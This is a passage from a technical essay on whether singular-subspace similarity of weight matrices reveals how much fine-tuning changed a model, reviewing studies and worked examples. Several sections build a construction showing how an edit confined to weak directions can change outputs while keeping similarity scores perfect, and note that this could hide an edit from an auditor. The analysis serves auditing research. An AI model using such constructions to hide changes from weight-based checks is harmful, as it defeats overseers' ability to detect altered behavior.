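For diag(2, 1) and E, both angles are (0.02 + 0.01)/3 = 0.01 radians, or 0.57°, as in the first table. For diag(1.01, 1.00), the first-order approximation gives 1 radian, or 57°, but the true angle is 31.7°. The approximation fails here because the update is as large as the gap. The leading subspace turns only if some leading vector i ≤ k turns toward a weaker one j > k, and for such pairs eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ both lie in the cross blocks.

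If the cross blocks are zero, the leading subspaces don't move as long as every leading singular value stays larger than all the others. By Weyl's inequality, this order is preserved whenever ‖ΔW‖₂ is less than half the gap. A larger change can reverse the order and make the subspaces jump by 90°, as with diag(3, 1) above. As long as the order holds, edits to the two inside blocks can greatly change the matrix's function without moving the leading subspaces, so someone who wanted to hide an edit from a subspace metric would put it there.

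The decomposition also helps explain why training rotated the leading subspaces of Turkoglu and colleagues' image models much more than random noise of the same size did. The base matrices and their gaps were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the updates. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix and k = 32, the cross blocks hold about 1.6% of the entries, so they contain only about 1.6% of random noise's squared size. They presumably contain a larger share of the trained updates.

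Singular values depend on even fewer of these numbers, because to first order σᵢ changes by eᵢᵢ, and only 4,096 of the nearly 17 million entries are on the diagonal. Random noise therefore leaves singular values almost unchanged, so their stability after fine-tuning is not evidence that training specifically preserves them. Zhu and colleagues compared the diagonal's share of each update with the share expected by chance in the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For a long reinforcement learning run, the ratio averaged between 1.02 and 1.35 across types of matrix, so training neither avoided nor strongly favored changes to singular values. For the earlier SFT stage, the ratio averaged between 89 and 1,364.

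### Gaps in trained weight matrices

The singular values of a trained weight matrix typically include a few large, well-separated ones, followed by a dense bulk. Most of the gaps between them must be tiny, because a 4,096×4,096 matrix has 4,095 gaps that add up to at most σ₁. Wedin's theorem limits the angle only at cutoffs where the gap is more than twice the size of the update. If ‖ΔW‖₂ is 1% of σ₁, fewer than 50 gaps can be that large, and the theorem gives no useful bound at the other cutoffs.

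Singular values in the bulk of a spectrum can be close together. In a random 4,096×4,096 matrix scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to about 2, neighboring values are about 0.0005 apart on average. A second random matrix with 1% of the first's Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of about 0.02, about 40 times the average gap. An update of 1%, which is at the low end of the sizes Altaf measured for instruction-following models, can therefore rotate individual singular vectors in such a bulk almost freely.

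Subspace similarity can still stay high at these cutoffs. Wedin's argument also works with two different cutoffs, comparing the old top-m subspace with the new top-k subspace for m < k. The gap that matters is then σₘ − σₖ₊₁, which can be wide even when σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is tiny. If the wider gap is ten times ‖ΔW‖₂, every vector in the old top-m subspace keeps at least 98.8% of its squared length inside the new top-k subspace. Only directions with singular values close to σₖ can leave. When k is in the hundreds, these may be a small fraction of the total, so losing them barely lowers the average similarity.

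So almost any update that is small compared with the leading singular values should give a high φ at a large k. This probably accounts for part of the very high similarity that Ge and colleagues found in ViT-Large, where choosing k by energy made k large. The same matrices could have low index-matched cosines throughout the bulk. Both scores would then be correct, because the singular vectors would have rotated among themselves while staying within the subspace.

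### Conflicting reports

Zhu and colleagues warn against tracking singular vectors by rank, since those with nearly equal singular values can rotate among themselves. They plot the angles between vectors of the same rank only as a rough check. The angles were small and smooth after reinforcement learning, but close to 90° for many ranks after SFT. The spectral gap explains this contrast well, because the vectors' stability depends on the size of the update relative to the gaps. SFT updates are often far larger than those from reinforcement learning, as in Altaf's measurements of OLMo 2 1B.

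Their subspace test is consistent with the small angles, because it measures shares of the change, and even a small change can consist almost entirely of small rotations. In a vision-language model trained with two stages of reinforcement learning, they kept the base model's leading input and output subspaces and allowed any remapping between them. The best remapping left a median of 87% of the change unexplained. Keeping the base singular values and letting both sets of singular vectors rotate left only 1.8%. Some of the 87% may be due to the cutoff, which was at 90% of the singular values. That is deep in the bulk, where directions near the cutoff swap easily. But the cutoff can't explain all of it, since the figure was 99% in a set of representative matrices with the cutoff at 20%.

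He and Cao found a different regularity when they compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-following and reasoning versions. The cosines between old and new left singular vectors were almost identical to those for the right singular vectors, apart from signs. He and Cao interpret this coordinated rotation as evidence that post-training preserves the semantic space built in pretraining.

The first-order formula predicts the same pattern without any appeal to semantics. Adding and subtracting the expressions for a and b gives

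a + b = (eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ − σⱼ) and b − a = (eᵢⱼ − eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ).

The rotation shared by the left and right singular vectors is divided by the gap between the singular values, while the difference between the two sides' rotations is divided by their sum. When two singular values are close, the shared rotation can therefore be large while the difference stays small. For example, changing the first row of diag(1.01, 1.00) to (1.01, 0.01) is an entirely one-sided update, yet it turns the left vectors by 22.4° and the right ones by 22.6°. Any update that is small compared with the singular values should produce coordinated rotations wherever the rotations are large. He and Cao found no such coordination between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which fits this explanation if the two models differ too much for a first-order formula to apply.

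He and Cao also tested the rotation by changing singular vectors in the attention matrices. When they kept the post-trained left vectors and singular values but restored the base model's right vectors, accuracy fell to 0% on all four benchmarks. When they instead applied the rotation measured on the left vectors to the base right vectors, GSM8K accuracy for the instruction-following model returned to 84.5%, compared with 85.1% originally. They conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what the model learned in post-training.

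A simpler explanation for the collapse is that mismatching the left and right singular vectors does severe damage even when the update itself did almost nothing. In the example of diag(1.01, 1.00) plus E, combining the new left vectors with the old right ones gives a matrix that rotates every input by about 31.7°. Outputs move by about 0.55, compared with 0.01 for the real update. The repair works because the left and right rotations are nearly equal, so applying the left one to the base right vectors approximately rebuilds the post-trained matrix. The experiment confirms that input and output directions have to stay paired, but it can't show how much of the new behavior comes from the rotation.

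*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that the spectral gap does not explain. The study fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on commonsense-reasoning questions and compared singular vectors of the same rank before and after. The top vectors were nearly orthogonal to their counterparts, while the lower ones were closely aligned. Gaps alone would predict the reverse, because the top singular values are well separated, which should keep their vectors stable, while those in the bulk are close together, which should let their vectors rotate.

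The explanation more likely lies in the numerator of the formula, which depends on where the update acted. Si and colleagues found that fine-tuning amplified the largest singular values and left the rest almost unchanged. An update concentrated on the leading directions, with almost nothing in the bulk, could leave the bulk vectors aligned despite their narrow gaps and, if it was large enough, turn or reorder the top vectors despite their wide gaps.

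Si and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduced new directions, often unrelated to the pretrained ones. Their cosines do not establish this, since vectors that swap ranks or mix among themselves can also become orthogonal to their old counterparts. The alignment of the lower vectors is some evidence against it. A new direction inserted at the top would push every vector below it down one rank, so the lower cosines would also fall sharply, unless an old leading direction dropped out at the same time. Subspace similarity with k just large enough to include the affected ranks would help distinguish these explanations. It would be close to 1 if the old leading vectors had only mixed or swapped ranks, and lower if new directions had replaced them.

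## How an update can change outputs while the leading subspaces stay fixed

An update that maps only weak input directions to weak output directions leaves the leading subspaces exactly in place, as long as the weak directions don't overtake the strong ones. To prove it, write the base matrix as

W = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ + U⊥Σ⊥V⊥ᵀ,

where the first term holds the k leading singular triples and the second, the remainder, holds all the others. An update confined to the weaker → weaker block has the form ΔW = U⊥CV⊥ᵀ for some matrix C, so the fine-tuned matrix is

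W′ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ + U⊥(Σ⊥ + C)V⊥ᵀ.

Let PSQᵀ be the SVD of Σ⊥ + C. The columns of U⊥P are perpendicular to each other and to the columns of Uₖ, and the same holds for V⊥Q and Vₖ. The old leading triples and the new triples from U⊥P, S and V⊥Q therefore form a complete SVD of W′. If every singular value in S is below σₖ, the old leading triples are still the leading ones. All principal angles are then 0°, and subspace similarity is 1 for both the left and right subspaces.

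Xiong and Xie (2025) proved most of this in *OPLoRA* while trying to stop models from forgetting old skills. They train with LoRA but multiply the update on both sides by projections that remove the leading directions. Their proposition guarantees that the leading singular triples of W remain singular triples of W′. They remain the leading ones only if the largest singular value of the remainder also stays below σₖ.

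Projecting an update away from the leading directions on only one side does not guarantee that the leading subspaces stay fixed. For example, let W = diag(10, 5, 1, 0.5) and k = 2, and add 2 to the entry that maps input 1 to output 3. The update has no component along the two leading output directions, but it rotates the leading left singular vector by about 11°.

### A worked example

Now let the entry of 2 send input 4 to output 3 instead. The remainder becomes the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its largest singular value is about 2.28, below σ₂ = 5, so subspace similarity is exactly 1. The first two singular values and the index-matched cosines at ranks 1 and 2 don't change either.

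| Input | Output before | Output after | Length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 0° |
| 4 alone | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 2, 0.5) | 0.5 → 2.06 | 76° |
| Equal mixture of all four | (5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.25) | (5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.25) | 5.62 → 5.79 | 10° |

The new entry could grow to about 4.87 before the remainder's largest singular value reached 5. Just past that point, the edited direction would replace one of the two leading directions, and similarity would drop directly from 1 to 0.5.

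A different cutoff would reveal the edit. With k = 3, similarity is 0.99 on the left and 0.73 on the right.

The update in this example is 18% of the size of W, more than the 1–13% that Altaf measured for instruction-following models. But an entry of 0.5, which is about 4% of the size of W, would still turn the output for input 4 by 45°.

### The same construction in a language model

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, trained language models under almost exactly this constraint. Their method, Subspace Tuning, applies only the weaker → weaker block of each step the optimizer proposes. They set k at 99% of each matrix's singular directions. In a 4,096×4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 weaker input directions and 41 weaker output directions, so training can adjust 1,681 independent numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Training can adjust more in rectangular matrices,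 because the directions on the longer side that the base matrix never uses also count as weak.

With this method, training on worked science solutions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 60.2% to 85.4%. Ordinary SFT on the same data reached 76.1%. In a 4,096×4,096 matrix, at most 41 edited directions could have overtaken protected ones, so similarity at the 99% cutoff can't have fallen below about 0.99. At a cutoff such as k = 32, similarity would be exactly 1 unless one of the weakest directions grew past the 32nd-largest singular value.

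The weak claim therefore holds for a real model as well as for a 4×4 matrix, but the size of the gain depends on the task. In finance, pathology and medicine, accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +2.5 points, though ordinary SFT did little better. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could not learn the science task with only 1% of the directions free, so Chavan and colleagues had to free 10%.

Xiong and Xie protected far fewer directions, closer to the k researchers usually choose. With the top 128 directions frozen, LLaMA-2 7B learned mathematics slightly better than with ordinary LoRA, scoring 49.4% on GSM8K against 44.9%.

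These experiments also provide evidence for the inference. In the science run, Qwen3-8B's average on five general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 80.1%, compared with a fall to 47.1% after ordinary SFT. Across model sizes and training methods, Chavan and colleagues found that Subspace Tuning reduced the KL divergence from the base model on encyclopedia text by a factor of two to four. Keeping the leading directions fixed seems to protect much of what a model could already do, although part of the protection may come from training so few parameters. But a model can keep its old skills and still acquire a new one that an auditor would want to know about.

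### Activations along weak directions

An edit in the weaker → weaker block changes the output for an input x by U⊥C(V⊥ᵀx). If a real model's activations had no component along the weak input directions, V⊥ᵀx would be zero and the edit would have no effect. We can't tell from the SVD of W whether this is the case, because the SVD describes how much W amplifies each input direction, not which inputs it receives.

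Nor does a direction have to be strong for training to affect it. Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Local Support Learning*, write out the effect of one step of gradient descent. A step on a training input xₛ changes the matrix's output for another input x by

−α g (xₛᵀx),

where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The change depends on how much the two inputs overlap. The base matrix's singular values along the shared directions don't appear in the factor xₛᵀx at all. Ben-Kish and colleagues also find that protecting the leading directions is an insufficient substitute for protecting the inputs a model saw in pretraining.

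Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) provide the most direct evidence on weak directions in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with random matrices. The singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries fall within a known range, given by the Marchenko–Pastur law, so values outside that range suggest that training has shaped them. Staats and colleagues found such values at the top of the spectrum, as expected, but in some matrices also at the bottom.

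They then compared the weights with the data by recording the activations entering each layer and computing their covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors are the directions along which the activations vary independently. For each right singular vector of the weight matrix, they took the largest cosine with any of these eigenvectors. In one of BERT's up matrices, this cosine exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the middle. For an unrelated vector in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.12.

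The result varied by matrix type. In the layers shown for Pythia and Llama, the weak directions of the up matrices overlapped with the activations. The attention output matrices showed no notable overlap in either their strong or weak directions, and Llama's down matrix showed little.

A high cosine does not establish that the activations have much weight on a direction, because a covariance matrix also has eigenvectors along which the activations barely vary. A second experiment tests this more directly. Staats and colleagues sorted Pythia's singular values into ten equal groups and set one group at a time to zero in every matrix of a given type. They then measured perplexity on text from books:

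- For all types, removing the strongest tenth did great damage.
- For the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank toward the bottom of the spectrum.
- For the up and down matrices, removing the weakest tenth did more damage than removing tenths from the middle, even though it changed the weights less.

In a third experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values from the fine-tuned model's matrices sharply lowered its accuracy. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning changed accuracy by no more than the normal variation between five training runs. According to the later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

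Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak directions, and they suggest that pruning these directions could erase a model's safety training. The comparison doesn't establish the first conclusion, because fine-tuning had a chance to repair the damage only when the removal came first. The experiment does show that a fine-tuned model's answers can depend heavily on weak directions, which is all that the hidden edit requires.

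*Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), which proposes another method against forgetting, instead treats these directions as redundant and therefore free to use for new tasks. Pythia's query, key and value matrices fit this description fairly well, but its up and down matrices do not. This view also partly supports the hidden edit, since a direction with little existing content can still acquire new content. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Qwen-2.5-7B learned new material better through its weakest directions than through randomly chosen ones, scoring 75.6 against 73.8.

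*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) raises a different objection. In the models it examined, fine-tuning changed singular values by at most 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated at either end of the spectrum. Restoring the original values had a negligible effect on performance. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not work by rescaling weak directions. Fine-tuning could still reroute them, because a matrix C can recombine weak inputs and outputs while barely changing the singular values.

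### Adding up across layers

A small update to a single matrix has a small effect on its output for typical inputs. If the components of the input x are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average squared length of Ax is proportional to ‖A‖²_F for any matrix A. The typical change in output, relative to the output itself, is then ‖ΔW‖_F/‖W‖_F, so a 5% update typically changes outputs by about 5%. In the worked example, the output for the equal mixture of inputs turned by only 10° because it lies mostly along the two strong directions.

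The argument has two gaps. Real activations are not evenly spread, so some inputs may have unusually large components along the edited directions. Later layers also don't necessarily respond to an output's overall length. In the worked example, the mixture's third output component tripled from 0.5 to 1.5, which would greatly change the output of a later matrix that depended mainly on that component.

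Small effects can also accumulate, since each block in a transformer adds its output to the same vector. The last layer converts this vector into logits, one score per possible token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the difference is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Reversing the probabilities requires a shift of about 4.4. In a model with 32 layers, a shift of 0.14 per layer is enough, because 32 × 0.14 ≈ 4.5. (The calculation ignores the final normalization and the effect of earlier layers on later ones.)

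The total is this large only if the shifts all have the same sign. If each layer's shift of 0.14 had a random sign, the total would typically be about 0.14 × √32 ≈ 0.8. The first token's probability would then fall from 90% to about 80% or rise to about 95%, and it would remain the most likely token.

Training tends to make the effects of updates to different layers add up. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate α changes the loss by −α‖G‖²_F for each weight matrix, where G is the gradient for that matrix. This change is never positive, so every layer's update pushes the loss down on the training examples. If the loss depends mainly on the choice between two tokens, every layer's update pushes that choice in the same direction. On unrelated inputs, the effects may not align, and it is more plausible that they cancel.

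Even when changes to different layers aren't aligned, cancellation between them may not protect a model. Altaf's random noise had no alignment between layers, yet it ruined the base version of Qwen3-0.6B at grade-school math and cut the instruction-following version's accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%. The noise had a milder effect on ordinary text. It raised the base model's perplexity to 33.1, less than the real post-training update did. Evidently, a moderate average change in next-token probabilities can ruin a task that requires many correct tokens in a row.

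### From one token to a whole answer

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so changing one token changes the input for every later one. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how much single tokens affect GPT-3.5's answers. At each position in an answer, they substituted other likely tokens, sampled many continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. On one trivia question, the correct answer was the most probable outcome until token 34, where the distribution abruptly concentrated on a wrong one. They found many such "forking tokens", including punctuation marks, across seven tasks.

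A small change inside a model can alter the rest of its output by changing which token ranks first at one position. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened one internal direction of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favors common words. In three math problems, this changed the top-ranked token at a single position, and the rest of the solution then included a quantity that the original solution had left out. The new top token had ranked second or third before the change. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and does not isolate the token's causal effect.

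But most tokens are not forks. Bigelow and colleagues expected most of a model's likely alternatives to change only surface features, and *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which three decision points shape the outcome and the other positions have minimal influence.

How much this limits the effect depends on where the probabilities shift. Suppose an update gives each token in a 200-token answer an independent 1% chance of being different. The chance that at least one token changes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. If only two of the 200 positions are forks, the chance of a change at a fork is only about 2%, so the update would usually change the wording but rarely the conclusion. An update that acted mainly at the forks could change the conclusion often while keeping the average divergence per token small.

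### Whether training finds such updates

Ordinary training changes more than the weakest directions. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on eight examples without constraints, 98% of the weight change involved the 99% of directions they would otherwise have protected. When they removed those directions from the gradient, 69% of the change still involved them, because the Adam optimizer rescales each coordinate after the projection. *Least but not Last* (2026) similarly reports that in methods that only start from a chosen group of singular components, the supposedly frozen components also changed as the trained ones rotated.

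Those results make an exact hidden edit unlikely to arise by accident at a 99% cutoff, but they are much less informative about the small cutoffs that most similarity scores use. With k = 32 in a 4,096×4,096 matrix, the weaker → weaker block contains about 98% of the entries, so even an unconstrained update could fall mostly within it. The opposite can also happen, as it did in the image models of Turkoglu and colleagues. The construction shows that behavior can change a lot even when the similarity score is perfect, but only measurements on trained models can show how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

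## Evidence that large training effects leave the leading subspaces nearly unchanged

Some published studies measure subspace similarity in the strict sense, by comparing the leading singular subspaces of the weights before and after training. Others compare flattened weights or effective rank, so they support the same conclusions only indirectly.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

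Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared how far RLVR and SFT rotate the leading subspaces of language models. They used released checkpoints from three base models:

- Qwen3-8B-Base, which the developers of Klear-Reasoner, a reasoning model, put through SFT and then RLVR
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after more than 3,000 steps of RLVR on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following
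- Qwen3-14B-Base, from which another team trained one model by SFT and another by RLVR, with matched scores in mathematics

For each weight matrix, they computed the principal angles between the leading subspaces before and after training, for both the left and right singular vectors. After RLVR, the angles were small across all layers, and the singular values were almost identical to the base model's. After SFT, the subspaces and singular values both changed much more. The paper plots the angles but does not tabulate them.

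Zhu and colleagues found the same stability in eight more models. Six were agents trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping. The other two were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

The paper documents the geometry of these checkpoints better than their behavior. It gives no scores from before training for any of them, and no scores at all for the DPO and SimPO models, so it does not show how much training improved each one.

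The Qwen3-14B pair is the closest to a direct comparison of geometry and behavior. Both models started from the same base and reached similar mathematics scores, so their gains were similar, but SFT rotated the leading subspaces much further than reinforcement learning did. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor guide to how much mathematics a model has learned. Rotation may still be related to other abilities, because earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that models trained by reinforcement learning transfer better to new tasks than models trained by SFT.

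Update size alone could also explain the contrast between SFT and RLVR. Qi and colleagues found that in models trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning, SFT accounts for nearly all of the total weight change. In the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, RLVR left 36–92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% for SFT. Zhu and colleagues did not adjust the angles for update size. Comparing RLVR updates with SFT or random updates of the same size would show whether RLVR avoids the leading subspaces or just moves the weights less.

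Their theoretical explanation relies on the incorrect version of Wedin's bound, which divides by the full spectral gap. The correct bound is nearly the same when the update is far smaller than the gap, so the explanation still holds for the best-separated directions.

### Whether the outputs also change little

Perhaps RLVR rotates the leading subspaces so little because it hardly changes the model's outputs. If so, a high similarity score would correctly indicate that the model's behavior had changed little.

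Zhu and colleagues give an argument that points this way. Many RLVR methods penalize KL divergence from a reference model. Others, such as DAPO, have no penalty but limit how much a single step can change the probability of a token. The paper proves that if one step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, then the change to any weight matrix satisfies approximately

‖ΔW‖_F ≤ √(2K/μ).

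Here μ is the minimum curvature along the directions the step uses, where curvature measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in the weights.

This result shows that a small change in the outputs implies a small change in the weights. Inferring unchanged behavior from a high similarity score requires the converse, which does not follow. The bound is also loosest in directions of low curvature, where μ is small, and Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR favors these directions.

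The limit also applies only to a single step. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so 100 equal steps in the same direction can produce up to 10,000 times the divergence of one. Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence rose steadily during a DAPO run without a KL penalty.

They also cite work arguing that even the final model stays close to its starting point. But a small average divergence per token can become large over a whole answer, because the divergences add up. An average of 0.001 per token, for example, would total 8 over an answer of 8,000 tokens, which is close to the limit in their runs on the 1.5B model. A typical answer from the trained model would then be about e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as probable under that model as under the original.

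So the objection may well be right if behavior means average divergence per token, but the Qwen3-14B pair counts against it if behavior means accuracy in mathematics. Settling the matter would require measuring rotation, divergence and accuracy on the same checkpoints, and comparing SFT and RLVR at equal divergence. *The Path Not Taken* does not report rotation for any of the training runs whose divergence it plots.

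### Training outside the principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also examined which individual weights RLVR changes. They rebuilt each weight matrix from its k leading singular triples and called the entries with the largest absolute values in this reconstruction the principal weights. RLVR changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and weights of small magnitude more often.

Part of this pattern comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bf16, a format with 8 significant bits, so a weight has to change by roughly 0.2–0.4% of its value before the stored number changes. Small updates therefore show up on small weights and disappear on large ones. Zhu and colleagues think rounding amplifies the pattern but does not cause it, partly because the training software accumulates updates at higher precision.

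A training experiment avoids this problem. They ran RLVR on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while freezing different sets of weights, and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights that training could change | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
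| Small-magnitude only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small-magnitude | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training on non-principal or small-magnitude weights came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps, and its KL curve followed the full run's most closely. This is decent evidence that RLVR can do without updating most of the large principal weights. But the fairest comparison, between the two halves of equal size, shows a difference of only about 1.5 points. KL rose slowly in the principal-only run, which Zhu and colleagues read as a sign that learning was hindered. Without a score from before training, we can't say what share of the gain each selection kept.

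The experiment is also weaker evidence about subspaces than the paper's term "principal directions" suggests, because a weight is a single entry of the matrix, not a direction. In diag(2, 1) with k = 1, for example, the only principal weight is the 2. Raising it to 3 leaves the leading subspaces unchanged, but changing the lower-left entry, a non-principal weight, from 0 to 0.5 rotates the leading left singular vector by 18°. The leading subspaces can therefore rotate even when the principal weights are frozen, and the paper does not report how far they rotated in these runs.

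Another experiment trained along the leading directions more directly by using PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the leading singular triples of W. In RLVR, PiSSA did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed early. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training along the leading directions. Another possible cause is that PiSSA's thin matrices start out large, so the same learning rate changes their product more.

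*Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* seems to conflict with this account. It reports that the part of a reinforcement learning update that helps reasoning lies largely within the base model's spectral space. Both can be true if that part is a small share of the update.

### Image models that forget while their subspaces stay put

Ge and colleagues report the highest subspace similarities. In the query, key and value matrices of ViT-Large, the 95%-energy subspaces had similarities between 99.55% and 99.96% after full fine-tuning. At the same energy setting, CERSA trains a k×k block in each of 72 matrices, or 10.5 million parameters in total. This implies a typical k of about 380 out of 1,024 and a chance level of about 37%.

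A large k does not fully explain the high similarity. Ge and colleagues also varied the cutoff for three layers of a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and similarity stayed between 0.9 and 0.9999.

Their conclusion that features from pretraining stay intact fits poorly with another of their experiments. They fine-tuned models on one of four datasets and tested them on the other three. Full fine-tuning lost 17.8% of the pretrained model's accuracy on average, while LoRA lost 2.3% and CERSA gained 1.5%. Yet on those four datasets, full fine-tuning left every reported similarity at 99.58% or higher.

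Ge and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a significant shift in the model's "parameter space". If a shift can cause this much forgetting while similarity stays above 99.5%, similarity this high is weak evidence that old features have survived.

The forgetting may have come from other parts of the network, such as the attention output and feed-forward matrices. Full fine-tuning changed these too, but the paper doesn't report their similarities. Training them with CERSA as well lowered its average accuracy on three datasets from 91.0% to 90.1%, and Ge and colleagues suspect that changing them disrupts pretrained features. An auditor who checked only the query, key and value matrices would still have missed the forgetting.

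### Nearly parallel weights

In language models, high values of the flattened cosine can lead readers to the same inference. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families with their instruction-following versions. Wang computed the cosine for each set of weights in a block and averaged the results. The average was at least 0.99 in every block of all eight pairs, and Wang describes a change this small as one that "preserves the block's function".

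The behavioral results do not fit that description well. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rose by 5–9 points in Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models. They stayed flat or fell slightly in Mistral-7B and two of the Qwen models, whose updates were the smallest. Across the eight pairs, relative update size correlated with MMLU gain at 0.82. This suggests that update size is somewhat informative about behavior, although the models also differ in architecture and training data.

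Replacing blocks provides more direct evidence. Wang took the instruction-following Mistral-7B and replaced all 32 blocks with the base model's, keeping the instruction-following model's input and output layers. The two sets of blocks had cosines above 0.999 and differed by 0.6% on average. MMLU barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.5%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. On twelve open-ended prompts, the altered model still wrote coherent and factually correct text, but it continued the prompt as a base model would instead of following the instruction. Twelve prompts is a small sample, but this change in behavior is easy to see.

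Changing a single block can have an even larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, Wang gradually moved only the last block's weights from the instruction-following version toward the base version. The model's loss on encyclopedia text rose by up to 2.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 16, even though the cosine similarity between the two versions of every block was at least 0.99.

The cosine did separate ordinary post-training from much heavier training. It fell to 0.52–0.75 for versions of Qwen2.5 that their developers had pretrained further on code or mathematics. When Wang blended all the blocks of two such 1.5B models with the base model's, loss rose by 6.7–7.8 at its peak. The same blending did not raise loss in four ordinary base-and-instruct pairs.

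Wang's averages probably overstate how similar the large matrices are, because they give small normalization vectors the same weight as matrices with millions of entries. Altaf left those vectors out and found cosines of 0.20–0.60 for three specialist models, including the two 1.5B models that Wang tested.

A low cosine doesn't prove that behavior changed either. Wang randomly reordered the hidden units in one feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and adjusted all three matrices to match. The block still computed the same function to within rounding error, but its cosine with the instruction-following version dropped from 1.000 to 0.002. Reordering the attention heads of three models, again without changing their function, lowered the cosine from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

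The high cosines in ordinary fine-tuning confirm that training does not renumber units this way, so the problem in the experiment is mainly a concern when comparing models of unknown origin.

### Effective rank and the claim that post-training is superficial

Wu and colleagues argue most explicitly that post-training has a small effect because the weights stay stable. They call it superficial because effective rank hardly changed, staying at about 85% of full rank in the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models they measured. In their view, post-training makes a model better at exploiting what it already knows but less likely to explore different answers.

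They built an editing method, Timber, on this idea. It takes the SVD of the update ΔW, keeps a number of leading directions equal to the update's effective rank, and shrinks the rest, by default to a fifth of their strength. They report that this improves the models' answers, as we would expect if the effective rank marks a meaningful boundary within the update.

Altaf reproduced the measurement but did not reach the same conclusion. In Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, post-training changed effective rank by only 0.13% and 0.06%. But random updates of the same size also changed it by at most half a percent in all seven base-and-instruct pairs tested. The random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones, so effective rank does reflect some structure in the real updates, but only comparison with random updates reveals it.

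The random updates cut Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to 4–6%. One of them had exactly the same singular values as the real update in every matrix, but random singular vectors, and it left accuracy at 5.8%. The real update produces a working assistant, but no measure computed only from an update's singular values can distinguish it from this random one.

Part of the collapse came from answers that ran past the length limit. But among answers that finished, only 7–8% were correct in the damaged models, compared with 63% in the base model. Altaf concludes only that an unchanged effective rank cannot show whether post-training is deep. One clear counterexample is enough to support that conclusion, even though the damage test covers a single model and a single benchmark.

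Timber adds little support for the original claim. The effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff is very high. In Qwen3-0.6B, it keeps 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the update's energy. In Altaf's test, the recommended edit left GSM8K accuracy unchanged at 62.3%. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter, with no cutoff, raised accuracy to 65.8%.

Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Altaf found a gain of 0.9 points, plus or minus about 3. The two evaluations used different prompts, length limits and numbers of samples, so a small benefit remains possible.

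### Real and scrambled preferences

Altaf also measured subspace overlap itself, but between pairs of updates instead of between base and fine-tuned weights. Altaf ran DPO on an SFT-trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 10,000 pairs of answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn.

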